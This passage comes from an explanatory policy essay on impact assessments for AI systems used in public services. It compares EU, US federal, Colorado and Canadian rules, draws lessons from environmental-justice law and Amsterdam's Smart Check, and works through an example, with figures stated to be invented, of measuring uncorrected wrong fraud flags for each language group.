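Several of these items correspond to parts of a burden. How often the deployer uses the system affects exposure, and the complaint arrangements affect recourse. A careful deployer could list low-income claimants or Somali speakers among the affected groups, but Article 27 doesn't name language or income. It also doesn't require a failure rate, so a deployer might describe the risk to a group without measuring it. The deployer then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, but Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to wait for approval.

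This duty was due to start in August 2026. Amendments covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July and postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A welfare office that installs a fraud check in 2027 might therefore not have to meet the requirements for another three years.

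*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the changes by citing late technical standards, unfinished national supervision and a heavier compliance burden than expected. *AI Omnibus*, from the European civil liberties group ECNL, objects that the delay withholds needed protection and that providers may rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. Deployers that want to start early can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights and which divides the work into five phases.

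### Weaker duties in the United States

Federal agencies follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. Agencies must test these systems before launch, monitor them afterwards and complete an impact assessment. ML Strategies (2025) describes the assessment as focused on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. That focus could include language, because US law sometimes treats language discrimination as discrimination by national origin, but it probably wouldn't include income.

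On paper, the memorandum has the toughest consequence of the four sets of rules, because an agency must stop using a system if it can't properly reduce the risks. But agencies largely judge themselves, and they can grant waivers, which they must report and disclose, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that a handful of departments were still working on the requirements after the deadline. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the memorandum leaves agencies to build their own compliance structures, so those with the least capacity may produce the weakest assessments. The memorandum also doesn't cover state agencies, such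 as the one that ran Michigan's fraud-detection system.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would also have required impact assessments from many private deployers. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law drops both the assessments and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

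The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) concentrates on recourse. If an automated system contributes to refusing someone a job, loan, home or public benefit, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can also correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though the deployer must provide the review only where "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system and examine the underlying evidence.

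Notices must be reasonably accessible to people with limited English. This is the most direct reference to language in any of the four sets of rules, but it applies to the notice, not the system's accuracy. The law also excludes content moderation, most general-purpose chatbots and some legally required fraud controls, so it doesn't cover several of the failures described earlier.

| | Canada | EU | US federal agencies | Colorado |
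|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Not named | Not named, but deployers must list affected groups | Possibly, through civil rights | Accessible notices |
| Income | Economic effects, but not clients' income | Not named | Not a stated focus | Not named |
| Other systems affecting the same people | Not named | Not named | Not a stated focus | Not named |
| Deployer's capacity | Staff training, appeals | Oversight and complaints | Testing and monitoring | Trained human reviewers |
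| Consequence | Stricter safeguards at higher levels | Notice to a regulator | Stop use if risks remain, unless waived | Explanation, correction, review |

### Do assessments measure the right thing?

Even a thorough assessment may measure something other than the harm people suffer. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues made this argument in 2021, after comparing AI assessments with older ones in fields such as the environment and privacy. Rakova and Dobbe quote their conclusion that the impacts in an assessment are constructs that stand in for harms. For example, a benefits office might record how often it wrongly flags claimants, while the claimants care about the evictions that follow. If the office alone chooses the measure, it can improve the number without reducing evictions. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want affected people to help define the impacts and an outside body to have the power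 to demand changes.

Defenders of measurement can reply that every assessment needs stand-ins for harm, because nobody can observe an eviction before the system is in use. Outsiders can also check a wrong-flag rate more easily than a general promise to treat claimants fairly. These are good reasons to measure, but they don't answer the complaint about who chooses the measure. The office could address much of that complaint by letting claimants choose some of the outcomes to measure and by later tracing what happened to a sample of people it had wrongly flagged.

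Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, argued in 2021 that regulators have to leave companies some discretion in assessing their own systems, because only the company that builds a system has the information to assess it. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits and make money will tend to use that discretion to produce harmless-looking paperwork. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people involved in algorithmic audits, whose biggest difficulties were getting organisations to agree to an audit and having no power to enforce the results. This fits Selbst's concern, although people who work on audits have an interest in stronger powers for auditors.

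Selbst still supports assessments. They are meant to make companies prevent harm early and to create records policymakers can learn from, and the second purpose can succeed even if many companies do the minimum. But the records are useful to policymakers only if someone outside the company can read and compare them. Canada's published questionnaires meet this condition better than a filing that goes only to a regulator. Policymakers also can't learn who bears the harm unless the records break results down by group.

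### Lessons from environmental justice

Rakova and Dobbe propose changing how audits are done as well as what they measure. They first recommend including more kinds of evidence and reporting disagreements instead of reducing everything to one verdict. They point to a British exercise on radioactive waste, in which specialists and members of the public each compared the disposal options. For a new fraud check, claimants, caseworkers and debt advisers could compare the system with other ways of finding errors, such as clearer forms.

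Second, Rakova and Dobbe recommend access to redress. People need a way to report and contest harm, and auditors should use those reports as evidence. The two also want protection for employees who expose problems. They cite other researchers who warn about "participation washing", in which inviting a community to take part makes exploitative ways of involving it look legitimate.

The third is attention to place, which includes letting communities develop their own audit methods. AI failures don't follow neighbourhood boundaries, so for a welfare system the relevant place is the office, with its particular claimants, interpreters and appeals staff. Two offices with the same software should get different assessments if one corrects most errors and the other corrects few.

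Rakova and Dobbe propose a set of questions, which they did not test on a working system. The questions also cover energy use, mining and harm to ecosystems, which are outside the burden discussed here. They could help an assessor decide what to measure, but they don't establish how much harm is too much.

### Laws that can stop a project

Most assessments inform a decision without determining it. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to choose the less harmful option. Similarly, a survey by the Tishman Center, a research centre at The New School in New York, found that most American cumulative-impact policies from 1997 to 2022 provided information or supported participation. Some directed funding or enforcement, and only a handful were meant to limit cumulative harm through permits.

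New Jersey's 2020 law is the best-known exception. It covers facilities such as incinerators, landfills and large sewage plants in "overburdened" communities, those with enough residents who are poor, belong to a minority or speak limited English. The applicant must assess existing pollution and health problems and what the facility would add. If the combined load would be higher than in other communities, the state must refuse a new facility unless it serves a compelling public interest in the community. For existing facilities that want to expand or renew a permit, the state can only impose conditions. New York and Minnesota have since passed similar laws.

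There seems to be little evidence yet on whether these laws reduce pollution or illness. New Jersey's detailed rules date only from 2023, and a count of refused permits would miss companies that never applied or built somewhere else. The Tishman Center also cites research on Maryland, where lawmakers considered cumulative-impact bills between 2014 and 2016. The researchers concluded that focusing on better analytical tools had led to a "paralysis of analysis" that slowed or prevented action. With AI, waiting for a perfect estimate of burden could likewise mean never acting on a clear gap in failure rates.

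An AI equivalent of New Jersey's rule would forbid a deployer to launch a system that adds to the harm done to a group already bearing more uncorrected harm than others. Unlike New Jersey's rule, it would have to compare the new system with the process it would replace. If New Jersey refuses an incinerator, the neighbourhood avoids its smoke, but if a city refuses a fraud-detection system, caseworkers still choose whom to investigate and make their own mistakes. A system that wrongly flags 8% of Spanish speakers' claims is an improvement if caseworkers wrongly flag 15% of them, even if the system's rate for English speakers is even lower.

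### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam came close to applying such a rule voluntarily. The city developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications staff should investigate for errors or fraud. It wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits, so it left out characteristics such as nationality, tested the model for bias and consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project's history.

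The first tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it didn't use nationality. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, which reduced the gap. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

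The pilot was short, so chance may explain part of the reversal, but the poor overall performance was reason enough to stop. The case shows that a good result on past data doesn't guarantee a good result on new applicants, and that a public body can drop a system after spending years on it. It can't show how often assessments prevent harm, since cities that ignore bad results seldom publish them. The council of welfare recipients had also objected to the project as a whole, and narrowing the gap in error rates would not have addressed that objection.

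### What an assessment should add

No government requires the full set of contents proposed here. An assessment would report failure rates by group with sample sizes, each group's exposure, other systems that affect the same people, the local capacity to correct errors, and a threshold at which the deployer must act. The following figures, all invented, are for a city that plans to use an AI fraud check on benefit claims. It first runs the system on past claims that staff have confirmed as honest:

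| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims tested | 800 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| 95% interval | 3.7% to 6.7% | 8.1% to 12.3% |
| Checks per claimant per year | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong flags per 1,000 claimants per year | 200 | 1,200 |
| Corrected before payment stops | 75% | 50% |
| **Uncorrected wrong flags per 1,000 claimants per year** | **50** | **600** |

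The system is wrong twice as often for Spanish speakers, but they suffer 12 times as many uncorrected errors. In this city, more of them have irregular earnings, which the office checks every month, and few appeals staff read Spanish. A bias test that reported only the failure rates would miss most of the difference. The last row still leaves out how often a stopped payment causes harm and how severe the harm is, because the office doesn't yet know either.

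The assessment would then list other systems that Spanish-speaking claimants have to pass, such as an automated identity check. Suppose that check wrongly rejects 5% of the same 800 claims. If the two systems' errors were independent, about four claims would fail both (800 × 10% × 5%). If 24 fail both, the systems are often failing the same people, and someone who loses one payment may be unable to prove their identity to get another. To find this out, the office has to run both systems on the same claims, which is easier when it controls both.

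Information on local capacity should come from records, not job descriptions. The office could report how many days an appeal takes, what share of wrong decisions are reversed on appeal, whether claimants can appeal in their own language, and how long it took to discover the last fault in a similar system. An office without these records can collect the data during a pilot in which no payment stops automatically.

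Finally, the city sets a threshold before it sees the results. Suppose the limit for each group is 100 uncorrected wrong flags per 1,000 claimants a year, calculated from the upper end of the interval for the failure rate. English speakers are within the limit at 67 (4 × 6.7% × 25% × 1,000), but Spanish speakers exceed it at 738. If the office checks Spanish speakers four times a year instead of twelve and corrects 90% of the errors, their figure falls to 49 and the system can go ahead, even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

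Using the upper end of the interval also keeps agencies from benefiting when they know little about a risk. If the city had tested only 20 Spanish speakers' claims and found two wrong flags, the measured rate would still be 10%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 30%. Even after both improvements, the figure would be 120, above the threshold, so the city would have to test more claims or delay the launch. Canada's questionnaire would instead give an unknown risk the lowest score.

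The threshold applies to each group separately because a rule based only on the gap between groups could be satisfied by treating English speakers worse. The city should also compare the system's results for each group with those of its caseworkers, and repeat the calculation after each major update. Choosing the threshold is a political decision. Claimants should have a say because they bear the errors, and so should taxpayers, who pay for undetected fraud.

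### Cost, privacy and the law

Small deployers may find these assessments too expensive. If checking a past claim takes 15 minutes, the 1,600 claims in the example need 400 hours of staff time, or about ten weeks for one person. A test that can detect only gaps of 10 points or more needs about a quarter as many claims. Independent hospitals test their predictive models much less often than hospitals in larger systems. Requiring assessments without funding them might lead small organisations to submit copied paperwork or give up AI that would help their clients.

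Sharing the work would reduce the cost. Article 27 lets deployers rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including ones by the provider. A state could likewise test a system once for all its benefit offices. Each office would then only need to measure its own exposure and corrections and test a small sample to check that the shared results hold locally. The full assessment makes sense only where errors can do serious harm, so a charity that uses a chatbot to draft newsletters doesn't need one. But expense is a weak reason for a benefit office to let a system stop people's payments automatically without checking whether it does so wrongly.

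Assessing harm to some groups raises greater privacy problems than assessing harm to others. Chatbot evaluators can write test questions in many languages without collecting anyone's data. A benefits office needs information about real claimants, but it often already has their income and preferred language. Data on race, religion and health is more sensitive. Since July 2026, EU law has let deployers process such data to detect bias, under conditions listed by the Future of Life Institute. The deployer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

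These safeguards also limit what an assessment can find. The deployer may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so a bank and a welfare agency could not combine their records to see whether they fail the same ethnic minority. Deleting the data early makes it harder to check whether a bias has returned. When a group is very small, even a published total can identify someone, so an office with three Amharic-speaking claimants should combine its figures with those of other offices before publishing them.

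In the United States, a public agency that treats people differently by race must usually satisfy the strictest constitutional test. Trying to correct a racial gap can also carry legal risk. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. In 2024 a federal court barred the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing rules against unequal racial effects in Louisiana, and in 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such rules low priority.

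The law restricts deciding claims by race far more than it restricts measuring failure rates by race. An agency that finds a gap can improve the system and its appeals for everyone, without giving different groups different cutoffs. Assessments by language and income carry less legal risk, though language can stand in for national origin. However, they cannot fully replace data on race. Researchers needed results by race to find the positions in the pymetrics hiring records for which too few Black applicants were recommended. An assessment limited to income and language would probably have missed those positions.
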